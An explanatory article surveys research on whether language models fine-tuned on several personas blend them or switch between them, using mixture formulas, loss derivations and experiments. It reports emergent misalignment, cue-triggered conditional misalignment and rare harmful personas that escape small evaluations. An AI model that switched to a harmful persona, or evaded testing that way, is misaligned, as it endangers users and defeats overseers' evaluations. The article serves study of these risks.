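# Blending versus switching when a language model is fine-tuned on data from several personas

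## What do blending and switching mean for a fine-tuned model?

A language model fine-tuned on text from several characters can blend them or switch between them. Suppose a developer trains a model on two sets of advice, one by a cautious adviser and one by a reckless adviser. A model that blends them would give moderately careful advice every time, while a model that switches would give very careful advice on some occasions and dangerous advice on others. Both can get the same average score on a test, but only switching exposes some users to advice as dangerous as the reckless adviser's. Much of the relevant research comes from AI safety, where experimenters train models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples.

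### Language models, fine-tuning and personas

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far. To produce a response, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. This procedure, called sampling, is random, so the same prompt (the text a user supplies) can produce different responses.

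A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains, the program raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token takes nearly all the probability and the response becomes the same every time. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up with about 0.98 and 0.02. Temperature therefore affects any search for switching. If the first of these tokens starts one character's response and the second starts another's, the second character can go from writing 40% of responses at temperature 1 to about 2% at 0.1.

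Developers first pre-train a model, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. They then post-train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

A persona is a character a model can write as, with traits that tend to occur together. The default persona is the assistant character a model adopts unless instructed to write as another. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant.

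A language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each of its layers. Researchers can record and alter these activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found directions in the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o that correspond to misaligned characters (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they pushed the original model's activations along a "toxic persona" direction, its answers became misaligned. Pushing the activations of misaligned models the opposite way suppressed the misalignment.

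Those experiments concerned emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that users electrocute themselves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the term to cases where both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning data, and where the change is not simply a loss of ability. A model trained on bad medical advice does not qualify merely by giving more of it.

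Emergent misalignment is a useful case for studying blending and switching because the fine-tuned model has at least two candidate characters, the helpful assistant and a harmful one. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect advice and found that misalignment depended on the fraction of incorrect data. This finding alone is consistent with both blending, where a single character could become more harmful as the fraction changes, and switching, where a fully harmful character could answer more often.

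### Five possible outcomes

Blending means that every response comes from one character whose traits lie between those of the training personas. The blended adviser consistently warns about some risks and not others. Its responses still vary in wording, and somewhat in caution, but around one centre.

In stochastic switching, the persona that answers a given prompt varies randomly from sample to sample. Shanahan and colleagues give a close analogy from the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, and then asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. No object was fixed in advance, and similarly a prompt may not determine which persona will answer.

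Cue-driven switching occurs when features of the prompt determine which persona answers. A question about boats might always bring out the reckless adviser and a question about gardens the cautious one. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) is named for harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains such cues. However, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that one person may write formally at work and casually with friends while keeping the same values. Similarly, a model with a single persona can change its tone between a legal question and small talk. Switching is more likely if the model protects the user on one topic and endangers them on another.

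A model can also switch personas within one response, starting as the cautious adviser and ending as the reckless one. Clear examples are hard to identify, because a contradiction does not prove a change of character. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised. Their best guess is that the model was portraying a single assistant but had learned inconsistent things about it.

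The remaining outcome is displacement, in which one persona takes over and the others stop appearing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a small example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, and its answers were resampled over 2,048 rounds. By the end, the model was answering the scientific questions in the emotional style, and its answer to a question about photosynthesis mentioned a "sacred invitation". The setup involved no fine-tuning, and the paper calls it lightly cherry-picked, so the example doesn't show how often mixed training causes displacement.

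A displaced persona may still exist in the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift of the assistant toward a darker character, which leaves the model's repertoire of other characters intact, from a decline in that repertoire. The two can happen together. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 benign samples fully suppressed the misalignment produced by training on insecure code. This quick recovery suggests that the helpful assistant was displaced but not erased, although the new training could also have rebuilt it.

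### The mixture formula

Statisticians describe switching with a mixture distribution. For a prompt x and a possible response y, the formula is:

p(y|x) = Σ wₖ(x) pₖ(y|x)

Here pₖ(y|x) is the probability that persona k would write response y to prompt x. The mixture weight wₖ(x) is the probability that persona k answers, and the weights for any prompt sum to 1. The symbol Σ means the products are summed over all personas. The formula corresponds to drawing a persona according to the weights and then drawing a response from that persona.

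In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to models that have only been pre-trained. They replace the sum with an integral to allow for a continuous range of speakers and states of mind. Two runs from the same brief description can then produce two different people, which Kang and colleagues do not consider an error, because the description fits both. They also argue that post-training aims at a single consistent voice and that the mixture picture no longer fits the resulting assistants in any simple way. The formula is therefore a hypothesis for models that have been post-trained and then fine-tuned on several personas.

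The kinds of switching differ in how the weights behave. In stochastic switching, the weights are the same for every prompt, say 0.7 for the cautious persona and 0.3 for the reckless one, so rewording the prompt doesn't change the odds. In cue-driven switching, each weight is close to 0 or 1, but the values change from prompt to prompt. Many cases could fall in between. For example, the reckless persona might have a weight of 0.02 on most subjects and 0.6 on questions about cars, so the prompt changes the odds but the persona is still drawn at random. In displacement, the same persona has a weight near 1 on every prompt. The formula as written doesn't cover a change of persona within a response, because it uses a single draw for the whole response.

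A blend is instead a single distribution, p(y|x) = p_b(y|x), where the blended character b has its own habits and is not one of the training personas. No mixture of the training personas can match it if they are far apart. The weights sum to 1, so a mixture can never give a response a higher probability than the persona most likely to write it does. A response that neither adviser would write is therefore rare under every mixture of the two, though a blended adviser might often write it.

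The word "mixture" also appears in "mixture of experts", a design in which a model sends its input to different subnetworks. But a persona in the formula above is a pattern of behaviour and need not correspond to a separate part of the network.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores each response for caution from 0 to 100. The cautious persona's responses score about 90 and the reckless persona's about 10. An even mixture of the two averages 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50, as does a blend halfway between them. But the blend's responses score about 50 individually, while almost none of the mixture's do.

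| Outcome | Scores of individual responses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blending, halfway | Near 50 on every prompt | 50 |
| Stochastic switching, equal weights | Near 90 or near 10, by chance, on every prompt | 50 |
| Cue-driven switching, half the prompts carrying each cue | Near 90 on some prompts, near 10 on the others | 50 |
| Change within a response, at the midpoint | First half near 90, second half near 10 | About 50 |
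| Displacement by the reckless persona | Near 10 on every prompt | 10 |

The spread of the scores distinguishes the first two cases. If each character's scores have a standard deviation (a typical distance from their average) of 5 points, the blend's scores do too. The even mixture has a standard deviation of about 40, because nearly every response scores about 40 points from the average. Its scores form two separate peaks with little between them (a bimodal distribution). If the persona changes partway through a response, however, a single score for the whole response might be near 50 and look like a blend, so the judge would have to score the passages separately.

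### What an average score can hide

A reckless persona can cause trouble even when it has little weight. With a weight of 0.95 for the cautious persona and 0.05 for the reckless one, the average caution score is a reassuring 86. A blended adviser with that average would be slightly less careful than the cautious persona on every question, whereas a model that switches between the two would give one user in twenty the fully reckless persona. A tester who samples ten independent responses from the switching model has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of seeing no reckless response.

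Researchers often report the share of responses below a cutoff alongside or instead of an average. Domingues and colleagues, for example, use a scale on which 100 means full alignment and count coherent responses that score below 30 as misaligned. If the caution scores above were alignment scores, that rule would flag half the responses from the even mixture, none from the halfway blend, and nearly all from a blend centred on 20. It would not distinguish stochastic from cue-driven switching.

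Real results can be ambiguous in the same way. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data lowered its mean alignment from 98.7 to 45.2 and raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The second figure shows that the answers didn't all score alike, but we can't tell from it whether the model gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same question, gave only harmful answers to some questions, or played a single character whose answers fell on both sides of the cutoff. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the misalignment that follows narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven across evaluation questions, which is some reason to think the prompt plays a part.

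In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on six narrow harmful datasets and asked each resulting model 350 questions. For every model, the share of questions with a harmful answer was higher when they took the worst of ten responses than when they took one. They conclude that these models give harmful answers inconsistently and that tests with few samples may underestimate the harm. Random switching between personas would produce this pattern, but so would one moderately harmful character whose answers sometimes cross the judge's threshold for harm.

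Tests of ordinary models, with no mixed-persona training, show how much a small sample can miss. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 safety prompts. When the number of responses per prompt rose from 5 to 150, the overall unsafe rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate, but not to find many of the prompts that could fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most predictable response, and with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

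Even a rare behaviour will occur many times once a model has many users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by estimating the probability that a given query will elicit a given behaviour. A test of 1,000 responses would have about a 90% chance of missing a reckless persona with a weight of 1 in 10,000, and that persona would then answer about 100 of the first million queries. More samples would eventually reveal the persona if the model switched at random, but not if the persona appeared only in response to a particular cue that the test prompts lacked.

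## Why would training on mixed text teach a model to switch?

Pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning both adjust a model to predict text. When several authors wrote the text, the best prediction is a mixture of what each of them would write, and a model that imitates an average of the authors predicts it badly. This is the main theoretical reason to expect switching, but the argument is exact only under ideal conditions, and fine-tuning may not meet all of them.

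### The training loss favours a mixture

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to make example responses more probable given their prompts. Each token in an example adds a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose the question of whether to take a small boat out in a storm appears many times in the training data, always with a one-word answer. The cautious adviser wrote 70% of the answers, always "Never", and the reckless adviser wrote the other 30%, always "Sure". An adviser halfway between them might answer "Maybe". The table gives the loss of four possible models in bits.

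| Model | "Never" | "Maybe" | "Sure" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with the true shares | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Even mixture | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cautious adviser almost always | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 2.00 |
| Average adviser | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 4.32 |

No model can do better on these data than the first one. The average adviser does worst because it gives most of its probability to a word that nobody wrote. If the cautious adviser displaces the others, the loss is also high, because every "Sure" in the data then adds more than six bits.

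The general derivation appears in Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. Let q(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the data, and p(y|x) the model's probability. The expected loss on prompt x splits into two parts:

−Σ q(y|x) log p(y|x) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first part, H(q), is the entropy of the data. It measures how unpredictable the responses are, and changing the model can't reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(y|x) log [q(y|x)/p(y|x)], which is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing p closer to q, and the loss is lowest when p = q. In the boat example the entropy is 0.88 bits, so the average adviser's divergence is 3.44 bits.

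If several personas wrote the data, q is their mixture, Σ wₖ(x) pₖ(y|x), where wₖ(x) is now persona k's share of the responses to prompt x. The ideal model reproduces that mixture, including the weights wₖ(x).

The same result holds for long responses. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithmic penalty for the whole response is the sum of the token penalties. The ideal model must therefore match the frequencies of whole responses as well as single words. Its responses can't open like the cautious adviser's and finish like the reckless one's unless some training responses do.

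Cross-entropy loss scores the probabilities a model assigns to all possible responses, so a model trained on an even mix of very cautious and very incautious responses can give high probability to both extremes and little to the middle. Training would average the examples if the model had to predict a single caution score and the penalty were squared error. The best prediction for an even mix of 90s and 10s would then be 50.

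By this derivation, the ideal model switches at random only when the prompt doesn't determine which adviser wrote the answer. If the reckless adviser wrote all the answers about boats and the cautious one all the answers about gardens, the weights are 0 or 1 on each subject, and the ideal model chooses the adviser by subject.

### How a response commits to one persona

A mixture can look like a blend if we examine one token at a time, because the probability of the next token is a weighted average of its probabilities under each persona. Whole responses are consistent because the weights change as the response grows. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds between two personas by the ratio of its probabilities under the two personas.

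Suppose two personas are equally likely at the start, and each token is twice as likely under the persona that is speaking as under the other. The odds in favour of the speaker are 2 to 1 after one token, 4 to 1 after two, 32 to 1 after five and 1,024 to 1 after ten. After five tokens the speaker already has a probability of about 97%, so from then on its habits determine almost all of the next-token probability.

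Real tokens vary in how much they change the odds. A word such as "the" barely changes them, while "never" could be enough on its own to identify the persona. Identifying a persona with a small initial weight also takes more evidence. If the reckless persona starts at 0.05, the odds against it are 19 to 1. Five tokens that each favour it by a factor of two raise its probability to only 63%, but ten raise it to 98%.

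The model draws its first token from the personas' averaged distribution, without choosing a persona first. That token usually fits one persona better than the other, which makes the next token more likely to fit the same persona, and this effect tends to grow as the response continues. For a true mixture, sampling token by token gives exactly the same distribution of responses as drawing a persona first and then letting it write. With equal weights, each persona writes half of the responses.

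Coin tosses provide a simple test of whether a network can learn to do this. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a two-layer transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences of 0s and 1s. Each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, which gave a 1 either 20% or 80% of the time. An average of the two coins would give a 1 50% of the time, whatever came before. The ideal predictor also starts at 50%, but its estimate rises to 68% after a single 1 and 76% after two, because the sequence is then more likely to have come from the 80% coin.

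The transformer followed the ideal predictor at every position. Feder and Urbanke also trained a second model on coins with every possible bias and tested both models on the original two coins. Over 256 predictions, the first model's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the theoretical difference of 2.290 bits, so it had learned that there were only two coins. Both networks were small and trained from random weights, so the result shows that such training can produce a mixture, but not that fine-tuning a large language model does.

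### Why each new sample starts over

The model's commitment to a persona depends on the tokens already in the response. A fresh sample starts from the original prompt without those tokens, and sampling doesn't change the model's parameters, so each persona is as likely as it was the first time and the model may respond as the other one. When a second question is asked in the same conversation, the first response is still in the text and makes its persona more likely to continue.

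This also explains why a chatbot playing twenty questions can name a different object when the user regenerates its last reply. The chatbot generates each answer to fit the previous ones, without choosing an object at the start as a human player would. Each answer rules out some objects, and Shanahan and colleagues call the probability distribution over the remaining candidates a superposition.

A conversation narrows the range of characters in the same way, but not necessarily to one. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing models before any reinforcement learning fine-tuning, and they took no position on whether the network represents the characters explicitly. They also noted that the game is easy to fix by having the chatbot record its object in a hidden monologue. A model that writes hidden reasoning before it answers could settle on a persona in the same way, but a new sample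 would normally begin with new reasoning.

Later researchers have tried to measure whether a model keeps to a secret choice. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes asking a model to think of a whole number from 1 to n and then asking, in separate trials, whether it is 1, whether it is 2 and so on. If the model fixes one number and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes must sum to 1 across the n questions. A very different sum means the model either didn't fix a number or gave false answers.

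*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports five games in which ChatGPT was supposed to choose a secret number and claimed that it had. When the player asked for the number, ChatGPT made one up in four games and said it had forgotten in the other. Five games on one account is a very small sample, but the result fits the idea that nothing outside the text stored the choice.

### Personas as groups of authors

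So far, each persona has been treated as a known author, but pre-training data come from a vast number of authors, who are often unnamed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* explains why a model might still learn to infer personas. A speaker's values and style persist across documents, so inferring them makes the rest of the speaker's text easier to predict.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to how models distinguish truth from falsehood. Although no source in the training data is right about everything, sources that are reliable on different subjects may share features such as a formal style, and a model could group them into a truthful persona. It could then infer from a question which kind of source would answer it.

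A test of the hypothesis used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of truthful responses to unrelated test questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Two control datasets of ordinary questions and answers produced no improvement, and a quarter of the true examples worked about as well as the full set.

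These results suggest that the model already had truthful and untruthful ways of answering and that fine-tuning changed which one it used. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of question. On a second set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also point out that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, so a model could score higher by answering "no" more often. In each run the training answers were either all true or all false, so the experiment doesn't show what a mixed dataset would do.

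In their second experiment, Joshi and colleagues controlled the authors directly. They invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, and its false meaning subtraction, so that they give 1. They generated equations with these operators from several artificial authors, each identified by a token, and trained a small transformer from scratch on the equations.

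In one version, two authors used the true meaning of all four operators most of the time, and a third mostly used the false ones. In the other version, each of the three was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. Both versions had four more authors whose equations covered only three operators, and the test was how the model completed their equations with the fourth. In the first version, it generally gave true answers for the author who had been truthful on the other three, and false answers for the author who had been untruthful. In the second, its answers didn't follow this pattern, and it tended to give false answers even for the most truthful author.

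Correlation between answers matters for switching between personas. A model can learn that a reckless answer about boats predicts a reckless answer about medicine only if the two occur together in the training data. Without that correlation, the reckless answers do not form a persona.

Joshi and colleagues also examined the activations just before the model gave its answer. For every author they tested, a simple classifier could recover both the true and the false answer far better than an unrelated one. For the least truthful author, for example, it recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96%. They concluded that the model computes both answers and then picks one, so fine-tuning might only need to change which one it picks. However, the experiment is closer to cue-driven switching than to stochastic switching, because a token always identified the author. In ordinary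 text, a model has to infer who is writing.

### Pre-trained models as persona mixtures

Kang and colleagues apply the cross-entropy argument to pre-trained models in general. If the data is representative and the model is trained to convergence, its replies should have the same distribution as human replies.

They compared seven pre-trained models with versions of the same models that had also been through post-training. Each model continued human conversations from several collections, writing eight replies to each. If a model matches the distribution of human text, then human replies should be about as predictable to it as its own. The measure of predictability is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many of the eight replies differ in meaning. These are some of the results on 1,024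 Reddit conversations:

| Model | Perplexity of human replies | Perplexity of its own replies | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, pre-trained only | 13.3 | 21.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-24B, pre-trained only | 10.7 | 17.2 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 5.1 |

The post-trained Qwen model predicted its own replies far better than it predicted human writing, and its replies were much less varied. Post-training had a smaller effect on Mistral, so the loss of variety differs between models. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since the post-trained models were instructed to simulate the user, while the pre-trained ones continued the text. Varied replies also don't prove that each had a distinct and consistent speaker behind it, because one changeable person could write eight very different replies.

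Kang and colleagues remark that two runs can produce two different people. This happens for the same reason that the object in twenty questions can change when the model's answer is regenerated. If a prompt describes only a 40-year-old nurse, the model may make her a devout mother of three in one run and a single atheist in another. Each detail makes related details more likely within its own run but doesn't affect the other run. An experimenter can keep one of these nurses by adding her new traits to the next prompt. Starting with a long life story also works, because few people fit it.

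### Fine-tuning as a change of weights

Fine-tuning a model that already contains many personas may mainly change how likely the model is to respond as each one. Marks and colleagues develop this idea in their persona selection model. They predict that each training example will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. Someone who inserts security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious than a competent assistant is, so training on insecure code should strengthen malicious traits in general.

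The prompt can change what an example implies. If the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is just following instructions. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which adding such requests to the same training data prevented the broad misalignment. This is good evidence that models generalise from what a response implies about its author, but it doesn't show whether that author is a blend or one of several personas.

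A stricter view is that fine-tuning is conditioning. A pre-trained model implicitly has a probability distribution over hypotheses about who wrote a text. On this view, training on a response raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the others, much as in a Bayesian update. In the mixture formula, the weights wₖ change while the personas' distributions pₖ stay the same.

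Even strict conditioning implies switching only if the model's hypotheses include the right one. Suppose the cautious adviser wrote half of a dataset and the reckless one wrote the other half. The hypothesis that the assistant is always cautious fits half of the examples very badly, and the hypothesis of a single moderate adviser fits all of them poorly. The hypothesis that either adviser may answer fits best, but a model trained mostly on text from consistent speakers may give it a very low probability at the start.

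*Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026) analyses this kind of disadvantage, in which pre-training supports some concepts much more than others. The evidence for a weakly supported concept grows with the number of examples multiplied by how much each example distinguishes it from its rivals. Suppose the hypothesis of two advisers starts out a million times less likely than that of one moderate adviser. About 20 examples make up the difference if each favours the two-adviser hypothesis by a factor of 2, but it takes about 1,400 if each favours it by only 1%. Pairs of personas with starkly different responses should therefore produce switching sooner than pairs with subtle differences.

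Post-training might also create a new mechanism, a router, that chooses among personas. Marks and colleagues call this possibility the router view. If a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, the model could learn to select whichever persona engages a particular user, even if no persona has engagement as a goal. In the mixture formula, the router sets the weights for each prompt.

The clearest example has two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies. It could also use Alice for most questions and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, so that neither persona lies. Both solutions give the same answer to a simple question about the Olympics. A question that also asked about another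 event of 2024 might distinguish them, because Bob would know nothing about that event either.

Marks and colleagues doubt that strict conditioning fits the evidence. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose the assistant's task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the pre-trained model it was built from typically gave each side about 50%.

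A model that only predicts text has no reason to favour the side of a coin that the assistant prefers. One explanation Marks and colleagues offer for such a bias is "persona leakage", in which the assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes. They also cite studies that found a few features in post-trained models with no counterpart in the pre-trained ones. If leakage also occurs between two personas in a fine-tuning dataset, each could acquire some of the other's traits, and the model would switch between characters who are more alike than the originals.

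### Which assumptions fine-tuning may break

The derivation holds only if there is enough data, the model has enough capacity, training converges, and the traits within each persona occur together. It also applies only to training that minimises cross-entropy. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the quality of its responses, can favour one kind of response over a faithful mixture.

The amount of data is a serious problem. The formula describes the distribution of responses to one prompt, but a fine-tuning dataset often contains each prompt only once, with a single response. A model could fit such a dataset perfectly by memorising which persona answered which prompt. Its behaviour on a new prompt then depends on how it generalises, which the derivation doesn't determine. This is less of a problem in pre-training because many authors write in similar situations.

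A model with limited capacity can learn an average instead of a mixture, even when the loss is cross-entropy. Fan's version of the argument assumes a family of models flexible enough to approximate the target. Suppose a model could only produce caution scores that follow a single bell curve. On an even mix of 90s and 10s, the curve with the lowest loss would be centred at 50 with a standard deviation of about 40, and many of its scores would fall in the middle, where the data have none.

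Large language models can write as more than one character, but learning which one to use may be harder than learning the characters themselves. When Feder and Urbanke hid the structure of their sequences, two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a predictor that ignored the structure, while eight-layer transformers with more training came close to the ideal. Developers often fine-tune large models by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, which may limit how complicated a rule the model can learn for choosing personas.

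Learning to switch also takes time. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. The best strategy was to identify which process had generated a sequence and predict accordingly. Early in training, the networks instead relied on how often each symbol had appeared so far in the sequence. With few processes, they later learned to identify the source, at first crudely and then more accurately. With very many, they appeared unable to store the individual processes. Two personas are unlikely to exceed what a large model can store, but a short fine-tuning run could end before the model has learned to tell them apart.

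The correlation between traits depends on how the developer builds the dataset. If each adviser is consistently careful or careless across subjects, one sentence of a response helps predict the next. If individual responses mix careful and careless statements at random, the ideal model will do the same. Its responses may then score near the middle and look like a blend, even though the training worked exactly as derived.

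Fine-tuning can also damage the personas it is supposed to select. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing each of 100 characters. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, the share of its answers at either end of the rating scale rose from 19% to 73%. A shift in the default persona alone would not obviously change how the model plays 100 other people. Fine-tuning on secure code also raised the share, to 48%, so part of the change did not come from harmful data.

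Answers to repeated questions also became less stable. Costa and Vicente asked each question ten times per character and calculated a score that falls as the answers spread out. Across four models, the score fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. A 60% fall means the typical spread became about two and a half times as large. Greater variation after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to show switching, since it also occurs when the training data contain no second persona.

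## What could produce one intermediate character instead?

The training loss favours a mixture of personas, but a network may combine two personas in a way that makes compromise answers more likely. This could happen through the scores it converts into probabilities. Researchers have also tried to build intermediate characters deliberately by adding changes to a model's weights or altering its activations.

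### Averaging logits and averaging probabilities

A language model first gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. It then raises the number e to the power of each logit and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. An average of two personas can therefore combine either their logits or their final probabilities. In this example, persona A nearly always answers "yes" and persona B nearly always answers "no":

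| | "Yes" | "No" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Persona B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.09 |
| Average of the logits | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Averaging the probabilities gives an even mixture of the two personas, so "maybe" stays at 9%. Averaging the logits is equivalent to multiplying the two probabilities of each answer, taking the square root and rescaling. The square root is √(0.90 × 0.01), or about 0.095, for both "yes" and "no", and 0.09 for "maybe". These values are almost equal, so each answer gets about a third of the probability.

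Logit averaging favours answers that neither persona is very unlikely to give. If each persona gave the other's favourite answer only 0.1% of the time, "maybe" would become the most common answer, at about 60%. However, logit averaging can't produce a compromise that both personas almost never use. If both said "maybe" only 0.01% of the time in the original example, the averaged model would say it 0.05% of the time and otherwise choose "yes" or "no" at random.

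Engineers use both kinds of average to combine trained models. According to *BUMP* (2026), averaging logits often produces sharper predictions. This makes sense for models that learned the same task and therefore mostly agree. For two personas that disagree, as in the table, averaging logits produces a flatter distribution than averaging probabilities.

As a response grows, a mixture puts more weight on one persona. If a model instead averaged the personas' logits equally at every token, both personas would keep influencing the response to the end.

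### Why a small weight update may act like a logit average

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its logits. When the change is small, its effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its size:

f(x; θ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ) · Δ

Here f(x; θ) is the logits that a model with weights θ computes for prompt x, Δ is the change in the weights, and ∇f measures how sensitive the logits are to each weight. Suppose one copy of a model learns persona A through a change Δ_A, and another learns persona B through Δ_B. A third copy with the change ½(Δ_A + Δ_B) will have approximately the average of the first two copies' logits.

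The approximation would be exact if logits depended linearly on weights. *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023) describes a method that relies on this to replace a group of linearised models with one. Real networks are not linear, so *Model soups* (2022) compares the loss from averaging weights with the loss from averaging logits. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the internal features of a weight-averaged model are close to the average of the individual models' features. The tests included image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about personas.

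When one model is fine-tuned on both personas, every example changes the same weights. As long as the changes are small, their combined effect on the logits is roughly the sum of their separate effects. This is a reason to expect some blending after a short or weak fine-tuning run, even though such a run is different from averaging two finished models.

The loss then corrects the model on its training prompts. If the model gives "maybe" a probability of 32% but only 9% of the training answers are "maybe", further training will lower that probability. The loss doesn't directly correct the model on new prompts, so blending may be more likely on questions that differ from the training data.

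A small update could also produce switching if the pre-trained model can already write as both personas. The update would only have to change the probabilities of the first few words, since the model tends to continue a text in the voice it began in. The linear approximation therefore makes blending plausible but doesn't show that it will happen.

### Adding and scaling adapters

A low-rank adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained two adapters for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), one to amplify the trait and one to suppress it. They ran most of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B and repeated some on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

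All ten adapters moved their own trait more than the other four traits. Multiplying an adapter by a larger number strengthened its effect, and multiplying it by −1 reversed the effect. When Baines and colleagues added a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier to the same model, each trait's score was close to its score with that trait's adapter alone.

The adapters still had strong effects after Baines and colleagues reduced them to rank 1, the simplest possible form. So a very small change to the weights can shift a trait, as assumed in the logit-averaging argument.

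These results are weaker evidence for blending than they may seem. A person can be both disorganised and outgoing, so a model that combines those traits doesn't have to compromise between them. A closer test would add an amplifier and a suppressor for the same trait, but Baines and colleagues used only one of the two for each trait in their five-adapter experiments. A trait's amplifier and suppressor change the weights in partly opposite directions, so adding both might largely cancel their effects and bring back the original assistant.

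The adapters had side effects too. A control adapter, trained to leave all five traits alone, made Llama apologise for nonexistent mistakes almost as often as the agreeableness amplifier did. When five adapters were used at once, scores on a general knowledge test were more likely to fall if the combined strength exceeded about 2, where 1 is the strength of a single adapter as trained.

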